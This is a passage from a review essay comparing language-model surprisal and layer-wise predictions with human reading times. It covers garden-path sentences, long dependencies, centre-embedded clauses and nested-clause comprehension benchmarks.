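Oh and Linzen explain the reversal by arguing that current models have better memory than people, both for what they learned in training and for the text they are processing.

The first of these is long-term memory. Someone reading *Elvis Presley was born in the city of* may never have known the next word, *Tupelo*, or may have forgotten it. A model trained on trillions of words probably saw this fact many times and retained it. This explanation is consistent with the errors on names and with the finding that models trained on less text match human reading better. In another experiment that Oh and Linzen cite, extra training on biology and physics textbooks brought a model closer to readers who knew those subjects, but too much of it moved the model further from them.

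A simpler explanation would be that the models memorised the test passages. Shain and colleagues warn that GPT-3 may have trained on the reading texts they used, all of which are available online. This could distort results for individual models, but Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which the reversal persisted after researchers filtered such passages out of the training text.

The best evidence about short-term memory comes from texts that repeat a passage. Models give the words probabilities close to 1 the second time. People predict the repeated words less accurately, and they speed up less than they would if they remembered the passage word for word. Factual knowledge can't explain this difference, because everything needed to predict the words is in the text. This shows that models remember text better than people do, but ordinary texts rarely repeat whole passages, so it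 doesn't show that the difference causes the reversal. Restricting a model's access to earlier words has also improved the fit to human reading in several experiments, but not in all of them.

Word frequency and superhuman memory are compatible explanations. Large models and people differ most on rare words, and memory may explain why large models predict those words so well. Oh, Yue and Schuler tested this by limiting Pythia models to the last 49, 24 or 9 word pieces. As the context shrank, the surprisal of rare words rose for every model, but it rose more for larger ones, so the larger models had been using distant text more. Larger models had also learned stronger associations between nearby words, such as *Elvis* and *Presley*, which require almost no short-term memory. Both abilities contribute to the reversal, but the experiment does not establish how much each contributes.

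One of Oh and Schuler's results is more relevant to syntax. They used a version of Gibson's distance measure to find words in Natural Stories that complete a long dependency. Larger OPT models underestimated the reading times of these words more than smaller ones did. We would expect this if connecting distant words takes people effort that the models' surprisal does not reflect. However, most of these words were nouns and verbs, so the problem with rare words may account for some of the difference. Groups based on word type, such as names and adjectives, were also more often among the main sources of the reversal than groups based on sentence structure.

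The reversal is evidence against the simplest version of the inherited-constraint view. If learning from human text gave models human limits, training on more of it should not make them less like human readers. Distribution matching predicts the reversal more naturally, because the training text contains the knowledge of millions of writers, and a model that matches it closely will predict words that no single reader could.

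But this evidence is mainly about knowledge and only indirectly about memory for syntax. Ordinary text contains few long dependencies, so a model could fit most words well and still differ from readers on the few words that involve them. Oh and Linzen describe the evidence for their explanation as preliminary. They propose asking readers which facts they already know, and testing people on texts that require them to recall a name or a short list after varying amounts of other material.

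### Earlier layers

All the results so far use a model's final probabilities. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, argue that larger models only seem less human-like because researchers have ignored the layers before the last. They used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an earlier layer directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. When they used the best layer, larger models fit human data at least as well as smaller ones.

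The best-fitting layers depended on the measure. The table shows the average gain in fit across models when surprisal came from the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. The numbers are comparable only within a row. In the maze task, readers choose between two possible next words, which takes longer than ordinary reading and forces them to process each word more fully.

| Text | Measure | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
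|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 23.6 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 1.6 | 8.2 | 31.8 |
| Dundee | Gaze duration | 16.5 | 17.4 | 10.4 |
| Filler sentences from an experiment | Gaze duration | 8.9 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Filler sentences from an experiment | Maze | 4.7 | 7.5 | 83.2 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that fast human responses correspond to early layers and slower ones to late layers. The comparison on Natural Stories supports this well, because only the task differs. Gaze durations on the filler sentences are an exception.

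The claim that larger models are as human-like as small ones is less secure. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the study chose the best layer separately for each dataset and measure, and evaluated the fit on the same data. Larger models usually have more layers, so they have more chances to produce a good fit by luck. Even if the result holds, the study used human reading data to choose the layer, while the model's predictions come from the last layer, where the fit is often worse.

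In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times in English, Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish from all the numbers in an inner layer of a language model (2,048 in mGPT), rather than from surprisal, which is a single number per word. Early layers generally worked best for early measures, but how they compared with surprisal depended on the language. The best layer beat ordinary surprisal for first fixation duration in every language except Turkish, but for gaze duration only in English. Surprisal predicted total reading time better in Greek, Russian and Turkish.

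The study also complicates the case for early layers, because the later layers of mGPT usually fit best when Tsipidi and colleagues used the logit lens. An early layer's full list of numbers may do well simply because it still contains detailed information about the word being read. The regression could use this to capture effects of spelling or familiarity that the baseline misses. Longer lists also give a regression more freedom to fit the data. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) reports that larger models' lists predict reading times less well than smaller models' after controlling for list length.

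The correspondence between early layers and early reading measures is therefore plausible for English but uncertain for other languages. It also does not show that the layers share a human memory limit. An early layer has had fewer steps to combine information from different words, so its predictions may be closer to n-gram statistics, which already fit fast reading well. The pattern may differ for constructed sentences with difficult syntax, where *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) cites evidence that deeper layers fit better.

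### Which models these results cover

Nearly all of these results come from downloadable models, and most are small by current standards. Zhu and colleagues tested models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and Tsipidi and colleagues tested models of up to 1.3 billion. The largest downloadable model in the English studies was the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, from 2022. Shain and colleagues also tested GPT-3, which is not downloadable. It fit reading times less well than the smallest GPT-2, despite having more than 1,000 times as many parameters.

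Researchers rely on older models partly because calculating surprisal requires the probability of every word in a text. Anyone can get these probabilities from a downloadable model, but the companies behind the strongest current systems generally do not provide them. Studying inner layers requires even more access.

It is therefore unknown whether the fit has continued to decline in those systems. Better knowledge of facts and rare words would probably make it worse, but the decline may have levelled off, since Oh, Yue and Schuler found very little difference in surprisal among the largest models they examined. Post-training adds uncertainty. Kuribayashi and colleagues note that in earlier studies, training models to follow instructions, a common form of post-training, had opposite effects on the fit to brain recordings and the fit to reading behaviour.

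## Do models predict the slowdown on long dependencies and misleading sentences?

Ordinary text contains too few difficult sentences to test models well on them, and its long dependencies tend to come with other differences, such as rarer words or a more formal style. Researchers avoid both problems by writing sets of sentences that differ in structure but use nearly the same words. They can then compare reading times for the same word after different structures.

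Nusbaumer and colleagues reported that in Natural Stories and another collection of ordinary text, a typical difference in the distance between subject and verb went with a difference of only about 1 to 5 milliseconds in the verb's reading time. The difference in reading time was about 11 milliseconds in sentences written to vary that distance.

Sentences with long dependencies test whether models predict the slowdown when readers connect distant words. Garden-path sentences, whose openings suggest a structure that later words rule out, test whether models predict the slowdown when readers revise an interpretation. Only long dependencies directly test memory for distant words, but there is much more evidence about garden paths.

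### Six sentences about a violinist

In STRUCTURALCOST, an October 2026 data set by Nusbaumer and colleagues, 475 native English speakers read sentences one word at a time. The main sentences came in 60 sets of six. The sentences in each set have the same subject and main verb, such as *The violinist … leaves the stage*, with different words in between.

| Words between *violinist* and *leaves* | Number | Mean reading time of the verb | Slowdown |
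|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 490 ms | – |
| in the large orchestra | 4 | 512 ms | 22 ms |
| that followed the conductor | 4 | 539 ms | 49 ms |
| that the conductor followed | 4 | 583 ms | 93 ms |
| that followed the conductor that worked in the orchestra | 9 | 504 ms | 14 ms |
| that the conductor that the whole orchestra admired followed | 9 | 553 ms | 63 ms |

Readers slowed down in all five longer versions, but the structure of the intervening words mattered more than their number. Four words without a verb added 22 milliseconds, which the researchers treat as negligible. A subject relative clause, in which the violinist follows the conductor, added 49 milliseconds, and an object relative clause, in which the conductor follows the violinist, added 93.

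Some of those 93 milliseconds may have spilled over from the previous word. In the object relative clause, *leaves* comes straight after *followed*, another verb that readers have to connect to *violinist*.

A simple distance account also does not easily explain the last two rows. Adding a second clause more than doubled the distance, yet people read the verb 35 milliseconds faster with subject relatives and 30 milliseconds faster with object relatives. None of the models predicted a speed-up nearly this large. Nusbaumer and colleagues suggest that readers adapt to the structure within the sentence, which makes the second clause easier than the first.

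There are at least two other possible explanations. People tend to read faster as a sentence goes on, by a little over a millisecond per word in a similar experiment, which would account for about 6 of the 30 or 35 milliseconds. The researchers also never asked a comprehension question about a doubly embedded sentence, so readers may have stopped trying to work out who followed whom. A fast reading time could then mean that a reader had failed to connect the words, and it would be a poor measure of how hard they are to connect.

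The experiment tested people's working memory by having them remember letters while checking sums. Nusbaumer and colleagues have not yet fully analysed whether people with lower scores slow down more on long dependencies. Memory-based theories predict the slowdown for single clauses, but the data don't yet link it to individual readers' memory.

### Correlations at the verb

Across all the words in these sentences, every tested model's surprisal correlated with mean reading time at 0.51 to 0.53. The models ranged from one based on counts of five-word strings to transformers with 12 billion parameters, so this correlation hardly distinguishes them.

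The correlations were lower at the main verb. For the neural networks, they were 0.31 to 0.39 when four words separated the subject and verb, and 0.26 to 0.41 when nine words did. The models based on word counts gave no reliable correlation at either distance, and none of the networks gave one when the verb came directly after its subject.

Nusbaumer and colleagues regard this drop as their central finding, but it is hard to interpret. Short, common words are quick to read and unsurprising, which raises the correlation across all words. This effect is much weaker when every word is a main verb. The researchers also calculated the correlations separately for each distance, so these numbers do not measure whether surprisal rises with distance.

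With four words in between, the networks' surprisal for the verb was lowest after the phrase without a verb, higher after a subject relative and highest after an object relative, the same order as the human reading times. The word counts could not reproduce this order, but the order alone does not show whether the differences in surprisal are large enough to predict the human slowdown.

The highest correlation at nine words came from the smallest version of Mamba, a design that compresses earlier text into a summary instead of keeping all of it available. Nusbaumer and colleagues see this as a hint that limited memory makes a model more human-like. The hint is weak because the two larger versions of Mamba had correlations of only 0.27 and 0.29.

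### From bits to milliseconds

To test the size of the effect, researchers apply the rate at which reading time rises with surprisal in ordinary sentences to the constructed ones:

predicted slowdown ≈ extra surprisal × milliseconds per bit

Nusbaumer and colleagues estimated the rate from Natural Stories, but only four models gave a reliable enough rate to use. Across these models and the five longer versions of the sentence, the predictions ranged from a speed-up of 3.2 milliseconds to a slowdown of 2.0 milliseconds. The observed slowdowns ranged from 14 to 93 milliseconds.

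Even the prediction of 2.0 milliseconds is not due to the dependency. It came from a model that counts strings of five word pieces, which are too short to reach from the verb back to *violinist*. The prediction must be based on the words just before the verb.

Assuming a larger slowdown per bit of surprisal would not help much. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, found that each bit of GPT-2's surprisal at a word added about 1 millisecond to the reading time of that word and about 1 millisecond to that of the next. At 2 milliseconds per bit, a slowdown of 93 milliseconds would require about 46 extra bits, which means the object relative clause would have to make *leaves* about 70 trillion times less probable.

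### Three garden paths

The study by Huang and colleagues was mainly about garden-path sentences. They recruited 2,000 people, enough to measure the effect of individual sentences, and compared each misleading sentence with a version that a small addition makes unambiguous.

| Misleading sentence | Addition in the clear version | Slowdown on the word after *remained* |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | *who was* before *fed* | 202 ms |
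| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | a comma after *attacked* | 150 ms |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | *that* after *found* | 64 ms |

In the first sentence, someone fed the lamb to the girl, but readers at first assume that she is feeding it. The word *remained* rules that out. In the other two, *the lamb* looks like the object of *attacked* or *found* but is the subject of *remained*.

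GPT-2 and a recurrent network both assigned *remained* a higher surprisal in the misleading sentences, so they predicted a slowdown in the right place, but it was far too small. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) gives a simplified version of the calculation for the *fed* sentences. GPT-2's surprisal was about 4 bits higher in the misleading version, which at 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a slowdown of 8 milliseconds. People slowed down by more than 300 milliseconds over *remained* and the next two words.

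People found the *fed* sentences hardest and the *found* sentences easiest, but the models also failed to reproduce this order across the three types. Assigning too few milliseconds to each bit of surprisal wouldn't change the predicted order, so scale alone can't explain the error.

Huang and colleagues also tested ungrammatical sentences, such as *Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working*. They based these on the *attacked* type, but no reinterpretation can make them grammatical. The error slowed people by 57 milliseconds, compared with 150 for the garden path. This fits the idea that some of the garden-path slowdown comes from repairing the interpretation, though the two kinds of sentence may also differ in how surprising the critical word is.

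### Reading on and going back

Self-paced reading hides earlier words, so readers cannot go back to them. Eye tracking can separate the time people spend on a word before moving on from the time they spend rereading. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 368 people reading the same constructed sentences.

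Researchers tested 409 sets of surprisal estimates from transformers, recurrent networks, Mamba and two kinds of model with built-in memory limits. For each set, they estimated how surprisal related to reading in 40 ordinary sentences from news and fiction, then used that relationship to predict how the same people read the difficult sentences. If surprisal explains difficulty in all sentences, the relationship estimated from ordinary sentences should also hold for difficult ones.

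The table shows the average difference between the misleading and clear versions of the three garden paths. The critical word is the one that rules out the first interpretation, such as *remained*. The predictions come from whichever model came closest.

| Measure | Critical word: observed | Predicted | Next word: observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word when the eyes then move forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
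| Increase in how often the eyes go back | 92% | 8% | 102% | 21% |
| Time until the eyes pass the word, when they first go back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted nearly all of the slowdown when readers kept going, but missed most of it when they went back to earlier words. The one clear exception in forward reading was the word after the critical one in the *fed* sentences, where readers slowed down by 33 milliseconds and GPT-2 predicted 11.

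The match in forward reading is less precise than the averages suggest, because the 17 milliseconds could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27. It also covers only the times when readers did not go back, and at those times they may have guessed the right structure or failed to notice the problem. Even so, the result makes it harder to blame the whole gap on poor probabilities, because forward reading should not have matched either if the models' expectations were completely unlike those of readers.

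Object relative clauses showed a similar pattern. In *The bus driver who the kids followed*, forward reading of *the* took 17 milliseconds longer than in *The bus driver who followed the kids*, and GPT-2 predicted a difference of 14 milliseconds. But readers went back from *kids* to earlier words 154% more often in the object relative, and no model predicted an increase of more than 24%.

These sentences matter more for the question of memory because the reader has to connect *followed* to the distant *bus driver*. Dependency locality theory predicts difficulty at that verb. In the eye-tracking data, the extra rereading came earlier, at *the* and *kids*, and readers went back slightly less often from the verb. In Huang and colleagues' self-paced reading data, the slowdown appeared at the verb, but they warn that it may have spilled over from the preceding words. The evidence that surprisal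 fails to explain some of the difficulty of object relatives is therefore stronger than the evidence that distance causes the unexplained difficulty.

### Why a steeper curve does not help

Timkey and colleagues also calculated the largest effect that surprisal could plausibly produce. The highest rate consistent with their data for time spent going back was 12.4 milliseconds per bit. The most surprising word anywhere in the constructed sentences, according to the model with that rate, had a surprisal of 25 bits. Suppose that the critical word had this surprisal in the misleading sentence and was perfectly predictable in the clear one:

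25 bits × 12.4 ms per bit = 310 ms

The observed effect on the next word was 584 milliseconds. The paper puts the lower end of the plausible range at 419 milliseconds in this calculation and at 441 elsewhere. To predict even a 419-millisecond effect, surprisal would have to differ by about 34 bits.

This assumes that reading time increases linearly with surprisal. Some researchers have argued that it increases more steeply for very surprising words, which could raise the predicted slowdown on garden-path sentences. Timkey and colleagues tested all such curves at once by comparing words with the same surprisal in the two kinds of sentence.

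GPT-2 gave some words in both ordinary and misleading ("garden-path") sentences a surprisal of between 12 and 15 bits. When readers went back from the word that followed, they took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past that word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 in garden-path sentences. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the gap. A curve that predicts one reading time for each value of surprisal cannot fit both types of sentence, since a curve high enough for garden-path sentences predicts far too much rereading in ordinary ones, and a curve that fits ordinary sentences predicts too little in garden-path ones.

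This rules out any monotonic function, in which more surprisal always brings more difficulty, but only for the surprisal of the models tested. Another model might give the two groups of words very different probabilities.

### Keeping fewer interpretations in mind

Models might underestimate human surprise partly because they give weight to more interpretations than people do. A reader who has settled on the girl feeding the lamb cannot fit *remained* into the sentence. A model that also gives some weight to the correct structure will assign the word a higher probability.

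Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars, networks that predict the structure of a sentence along with its words. They varied how many possible structures the network kept after each word, from one to 1,000. Predicted garden-path effects were generally largest when it kept between two and ten. When it kept only one, it analyzed sentences so poorly that *remained* was about equally surprising in both versions.

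Even the largest predicted slowdowns were far smaller than those in human readers. The researchers then discarded every structure compatible with the correct interpretation, so that the network had to predict *remained* as if the girl were certainly feeding the lamb. The predicted slowdown was still far too small. The network gives an ungrammatical word a low probability, but not nearly low enough to account for how much people slow down.

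Keeping fewer structures also worsened the fit to ordinary sentences. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen point out that if people had a fixed limit of this kind, the same number of structures should have worked best for both kinds of sentence. Timkey and colleagues likewise found that using models that forget some of the earlier words did not improve their predictions of rereading.

### Later layers

Earlier layers of a transformer often match human reading of ordinary text better than the last layer. In *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also holds for difficult sentences. They computed word probabilities from every layer of 19 models and used them to predict the reading times in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

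Later layers came closer than early layers to predicting the human slowdown, the reverse of the result for ordinary text. Early layers predicted almost no slowdown because they gave *remained* about the same surprisal in the misleading and clear versions. They may respond mostly to nearby words, and *the lamb remained* is acceptable on its own. No layer of any model predicted the full slowdown.

The researchers compare this with the idea that people normally read shallowly and process a sentence more deeply when something goes wrong. They also tried to measure the change directly by comparing the predictions of the first and last layers. That comparison improved the fit to reading times in most conditions but predicted slowdowns of under 10 milliseconds for the difficult constructions.

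These findings make it harder to use early layers as a general model of human reading. The layer that best models the reading of newspaper text barely responds to garden-path sentences. Using early layers for easy words and late layers for hard ones would require a separate account of when to switch, and a standard transformer has no such switch because it runs every word through all its layers.

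### Measuring changes in structure

Surprisal combines several kinds of surprise. Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, separate the part that concerns structure. Their starting point is that we can split the surprisal of a word in two:

surprisal = change in beliefs about structure + remaining surprisal of the word

The second term is how unexpected the word is after the reader has revised the structure. *The dog chased the table* and *The dog chased the cat* have the same structure, so their final words change the reader's beliefs about it by similar amounts, but *table* is much more surprising than *cat*. In a garden-path sentence, readers' difficulty may come mainly from the first term.

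To measure that term, Zhou and colleagues trained a parser that assigns a probability to every possible set of dependencies for a sentence, including those involving words still to come. They then compared these probabilities before and after each new word. This measure ranked the three types of garden-path sentence in the same order of difficulty as people did. Ordinary surprisal ranked the *fed* sentences, which people found hardest, as about as difficult as the easiest type.

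The measure worked best in versions that gave the most weight to changes in the most likely structures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that readers may keep only a few interpretations in mind, which would be consistent with limited memory. But the measure underpredicted all three slowdowns, even when the researchers fitted it directly to the reading times of garden-path sentences. It was also no better than other measures at predicting which sentences of the same type would be hardest.

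Theories of memory do not necessarily succeed where surprisal fails. Vrazitulis, McCurdy and Vasishth, in *Surprisal Outperforms Other Automatically Computable Predictive Metrics*, tested five alternatives on Huang and colleagues' data, including the integration cost from dependency locality theory and two measures of interference. They combined some of these with a count of the dependencies that changed at the critical word. None consistently did better than surprisal, and where surprisal predicted too small a slowdown, the alternatives tended to do even worse.

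Integration cost fails to explain garden paths, but that is only weak evidence on whether distance slows readers in sentences like those about the violinist. In *The girl fed the lamb remained*, three words separate *girl* from *remained*. In the clear version, with *who was*, five do. An account based on distance in words therefore predicts that the misleading sentence will be slightly easier, which makes garden paths a poor test of such an account.

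### A model trained to slow down

All the models so far were trained on text but not on how long people take to read it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* adds that training, adjusting GPT-2 so that its surprisal better predicts reading times for garden-path sentences. It then tests the adjusted model on sentences with different ambiguous verbs and different words at the critical point.

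| Sentence type | Share of the human slowdown before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *fed* | 7% | 73% |
| *attacked* | 15% | 73% |
| *found* | 19% | 83% |

The adjusted model also ranked the three types correctly and fit reading times for ordinary text better than before. Training it on only the *fed* sentences raised its predicted slowdown for the *found* sentences from 9.6 to 51.5 milliseconds, so it had evidently learned something more general than which particular sentences are surprising.

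So there are word probabilities that account for most of the slowdown in self-paced reading. This weakens the argument that surprisal can't explain garden-path difficulty because existing models fail to predict it. But the adjusted model is worse at predicting text, and its perplexity on Natural Stories rose from 53 to 80. To resemble readers more closely, it had to move away from the distribution of words that people write. We would expect the opposite if learning that distribution were enough to give a model human difficulties.

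The method worked much less well for relative clauses. After similar training on pairs such as *The reporter that the senator attacked* and *The reporter that attacked the senator*, the best model captured only 22% of the extra time people spend on the verb in the object relative. The training also worsened the fit to ordinary reading in most tests across three sizes of GPT-2, though the best model was a partial exception. The researchers expected the method to work less well here, because many psychologists attribute the difficulty at that verb to memory for the distant noun. These results suggest that distance causes a kind of difficulty that word probabilities capture poorly, although the training set was small and the human effect is smaller and harder to learn than that of a garden path.

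The researchers tested the adjusted models only on self-paced reading. Eye tracking would be a harder test. Ordinary GPT-2 already comes close to predicting the slowdown in forward reading. If its surprisal for the critical word rose enough to explain the rereading too, it might predict far too long a reading time for readers who did not reread.

### What surprisal theory was supposed to explain

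Defenders of surprisal can reply that its failure to predict rereading doesn't count against it, because surprisal measures the difficulty caused by an unexpected word, and repairing a mistaken interpretation is a separate process.

Surprisal theory was originally meant to explain garden-path sentences too, and Hale applied it to them in 2001. In Levy's version, changing from one interpretation to another is just a shift in probability, which surprisal already measures, so the theory needs no separate repair process. If readers do use one, Levy's version is wrong or at least incomplete.

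A more modest theory is still possible, and Timkey and colleagues suggest two forms of it. Surprisal might measure only the effort of recognising a word, or it might also include the effort of fitting the word into the sentence when this goes smoothly. Either would explain why surprisal predicts forward reading but not rereading. Both need a further theory of when interpretation fails and how readers recover. That theory could well involve memory, for example if readers go back because they have already discarded the interpretation they need.

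Cotterell's objection also applies to the adjusted GPT-2. If researchers may train a model on reading times until it fits, almost no result could count against the theory. The paper on the adjusted models proposes limiting which probabilities are allowed, perhaps to those a model could learn from as much natural text as a person encounters. Another option is to require evidence that the brain represents the competing interpretations.

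Studies of models trained only on text fairly consistently find that surprisal rises at most of the places where people have difficulty, but by far less than would be needed to explain the human slowdown. Timkey and colleagues found that models with more parameters and more training predicted even smaller garden-path effects. The largest models they tested had 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, but the trend gives no reason to expect human-sized effects from larger models.

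Distribution matching predicts this result. The verb that goes with "the violinist" becomes only a little less predictable after a relative clause, and the models' surprisal rises only a little too. An inherited memory limit could have produced a larger rise, but the models show no sign of that.

However, models with a deliberate memory limit also failed the test, which makes it less decisive. They may have failed because a memory failure doesn't always make the next word surprising. A reader who has lost track of the violinist after *that the conductor followed* may still expect a verb, and a model with the same problem might still assign a verb high probability. Its surprisal for *leaves* would then hardly rise, even if it had retained no information about who was leaving.

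## Do models misunderstand the sentences that people misunderstand?

Reading times and surprisal can fail to reveal a misunderstanding. Asking a question about the sentence is a more direct test. Psychologists have long done this with nested clauses, which most people find very hard, and researchers now ask language models the same kinds of questions.

### Building a nested sentence

Centre embedding places one clause inside another, and we can do it repeatedly:

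1. *The actor called the dancer.*
2. *The actor who the doctor visited called the dancer.*
3. *The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched visited called the dancer.*

The second sentence is easy enough. In the third, three nouns still lack verbs when the reader reaches *reporter*, and the verbs then come in the reverse order of their subjects. The reporter watched the doctor, the doctor visited the actor, and the actor called the dancer. Readers tend to lose track at *visited*, where they have to look back past *reporter* to find the verb's subject.

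*Information-Theoretic Storage Cost in Sentence Comprehension* (2026) pairs the third sentence with *The reporter watched the doctor who visited the actor who called the dancer*. This version uses the same words and describes the same events, but the reader never has to remember more than one noun before reaching its verb. The vocabulary and the number of clauses therefore can't explain why the nested version is so much harder.

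In *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension* (Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues, 2010), English speakers correctly answered only 54% to 58% of yes–no questions about doubly nested sentences across three experiments, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers included the questions mainly to keep people attentive, so the scores are a rough measure of understanding.

### Competence and performance

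The psychologist George Miller and Noam Chomsky argued in 1963 that people struggle with double nesting because they run out of working memory, not because English grammar forbids it. In their view, the grammar allows any number of nested clauses. Chomsky later used "competence" for speakers' knowledge of their grammar and "performance" for their actual use of language, including its lapses.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defends this explanation. A sentence that breaks a rule of grammar, such as *John ate apple the*, is simply wrong. Nested sentences get worse with each level, but improve if the innermost noun is a pronoun, as in *The actor who the doctor who I watched visited called the dancer*. A rule against nesting beyond a certain depth would predict neither effect.

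Memory limits could make deeper nesting gradually harder, but so could lack of practice. Writers seldom nest clauses more than two deep, so each further level is less familiar to both people and models, and both might do badly on deep nesting for this reason.

### The missing verb

In the 1980s, linguists noticed that a doubly nested English sentence can sound better with a verb missing. *The actor who the doctor who the reporter watched called the dancer* is ungrammatical because it has three subjects and only two verbs. Yet people in a 1999 study by Edward Gibson and James Thomas rated such sentences no worse than complete ones, and people in a later study rated them better.

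Gibson and Thomas proposed that readers forget one of the verbs they were expecting, which psychologists call structural forgetting. In their account, the cost of each expectation is the number of new people or things mentioned since it arose. At *reporter*, the costs are as follows:

| What the reader still expects | Cost |
|---|---|
| *called* | 0, by assumption |
| *visited*, and the object position that the first *who* fills | 2 + 2 = 4 |
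| *watched*, and the object position that the second *who* fills | 1 + 1 = 2 |

If the total of 6 is too much, the reader drops the expectation that takes the most memory, which is the one for *visited*. A sentence with two verbs then seems complete, and the reader can't fit in the third verb of the correct sentence.

Vasishth and colleagues found the same pattern in reading. English speakers read the end of the sentence faster when the middle verb was missing, and they answered more of the questions correctly. But German speakers reading German slowed down when the verb was missing.

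### German and Dutch readers

German puts the verb at the end of a subordinate clause, so German speakers often have to wait for it. Vasishth and colleagues suggested that this experience makes them better at keeping an expected verb in mind. But German also requires commas around relative clauses, and a missing comma could have alerted readers to the missing verb.

Dutch has similar word order but doesn't require the commas. *Cross-Linguistic Differences in Processing Double-Embedded Relative Clauses* (Frank, Trompenaars and Vasishth, 2016) found that Dutch speakers also read Dutch sentences more slowly when the verb was missing, although the effect was only borderline significant.

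They then gave English sentences to German and Dutch speakers who knew English well. Like native English speakers, both groups read the ungrammatical sentences faster. If speaking German or Dutch had improved their memory for expected verbs in general, it should have helped them in English too, since other studies suggest bilingual people have the same working-memory capacity in both languages.

The effect was also larger for the Dutch speakers, who were students of English and scored higher on an English test. They took roughly a quarter longer to read the word after the last verb in complete sentences than in incomplete ones, while the German speakers took about 8% longer.

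Neither comparison between languages is perfect. The Dutch sentences used subject relative clauses, as in *the mother who frightened the daughter*, while the English ones used object relatives, which are harder to read. The German sentences also used object relatives but had the commas. No single flaw affects both comparisons, so word order remains the simplest explanation.

Frank and colleagues attribute the effect to experience with each language. Three verbs in a row are much rarer in English than in German or Dutch, so people reading English don't expect a third verb after the first two. If this explanation is right, reading several complete nested sentences during the experiment should have weakened the effect, but it didn't. The researchers suggest that people may need more exposure than the experiment gave them.

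### One network, two languages

To test whether the statistics of a language could produce this difference, Frank and colleagues used a simple recurrent network trained on more than ten million Dutch and English sentences. They measured its surprisal at the word after the last verb:

| Language | Complete sentence | Middle verb missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 3.49 | 4.40 |
| English | 2.46 | 2.15 |

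The missing verb raised the network's surprisal in Dutch and lowered it in English, matching how people seem to react. Since one network processed both languages, a difference in capacity can't explain the reversal. Similarly, in an earlier simulation by Felix Engelmann and Shravan Vasishth, networks trained on small artificial languages were more prone to the error when heads came first.

The network does not match people exactly. Human readers probably slow down at this word because they have difficulty with the verb before it, but in English the network showed no statistically reliable difference at that verb.

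These results don't rule out a role for memory. A system that kept perfect track of all three nouns would detect the missing verb in either language, but the network didn't detect it in English. Limited memory and experience may work together, with a reader or network retaining the kinds of information that are usually useful in its language. An error that looks like a direct result of limited memory can therefore be partly learned, even in people.

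### Agreement in nested clauses

*Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with nested clauses, such as *The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are …*. It checked whether each model gave *holds* a higher probability than *hold*, and *are* a higher probability than *is*. The results seemed to show a serious weakness in transformers.

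The models made almost no errors on *holds* until *near the cabinets* was added; then all four chose *hold* more than half the time. This happened in only one combination of singular and plural nouns, where a singular subject came between two plural ones, so the paper's title makes the failure sound more general than it was.

The models did better on the outer verb, *are*, than on the inner verb, even though *are* is further from its subject. In an earlier experiment, people also found the inner verb harder, although they stayed above chance. Distance alone therefore doesn't explain the models' errors or people's errors.

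Andrew Lampinen replied that the comparison was unfair. The people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentence. He gave two versions of Chinchilla, a transformer from Google DeepMind, a few example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reports that with two examples the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people, and the 70-billion-parameter version did better on almost all the structures. Both improved further with eight examples.

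Size alone does not seem to explain Chinchilla's improvement over GPT-2, since Millière notes that GPT-3, which is larger than both, failed on the same difficult combination when given no examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people were near chance the first few times they met the hardest sentences, even after training.

Two example sentences do not give a model more memory. If they correct its errors, the model could already connect the words and had failed for some other reason, perhaps because such sentences are rare in ordinary text. People also improved, which suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of their difficulty too.

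### Up to six levels of nesting

Later studies asked models who did what. In 2025, Daniel Hardt tested models on sentences with one to four levels of nesting. According to *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), GPT-4 remained accurate up to three or four levels. But Hardt did not control for plausibility, so a model might have answered some questions from general knowledge, for example by guessing who did the chasing from the words *cat*, *dog* and *chased* alone.

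Madhusudan and colleagues built a benchmark, CenterBench, to test whether models use a sentence's structure or rely on what is plausible. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with one to six levels of nesting. Half of the sentences are plausible. The other half have the same structures, but with the verbs swapped to make them implausible, as in *The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail*.

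The table shows how accurately Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, answers the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did something to someone else. In reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate steps before it answers.

| Levels | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
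| 2 | 88.4% | 81.8% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
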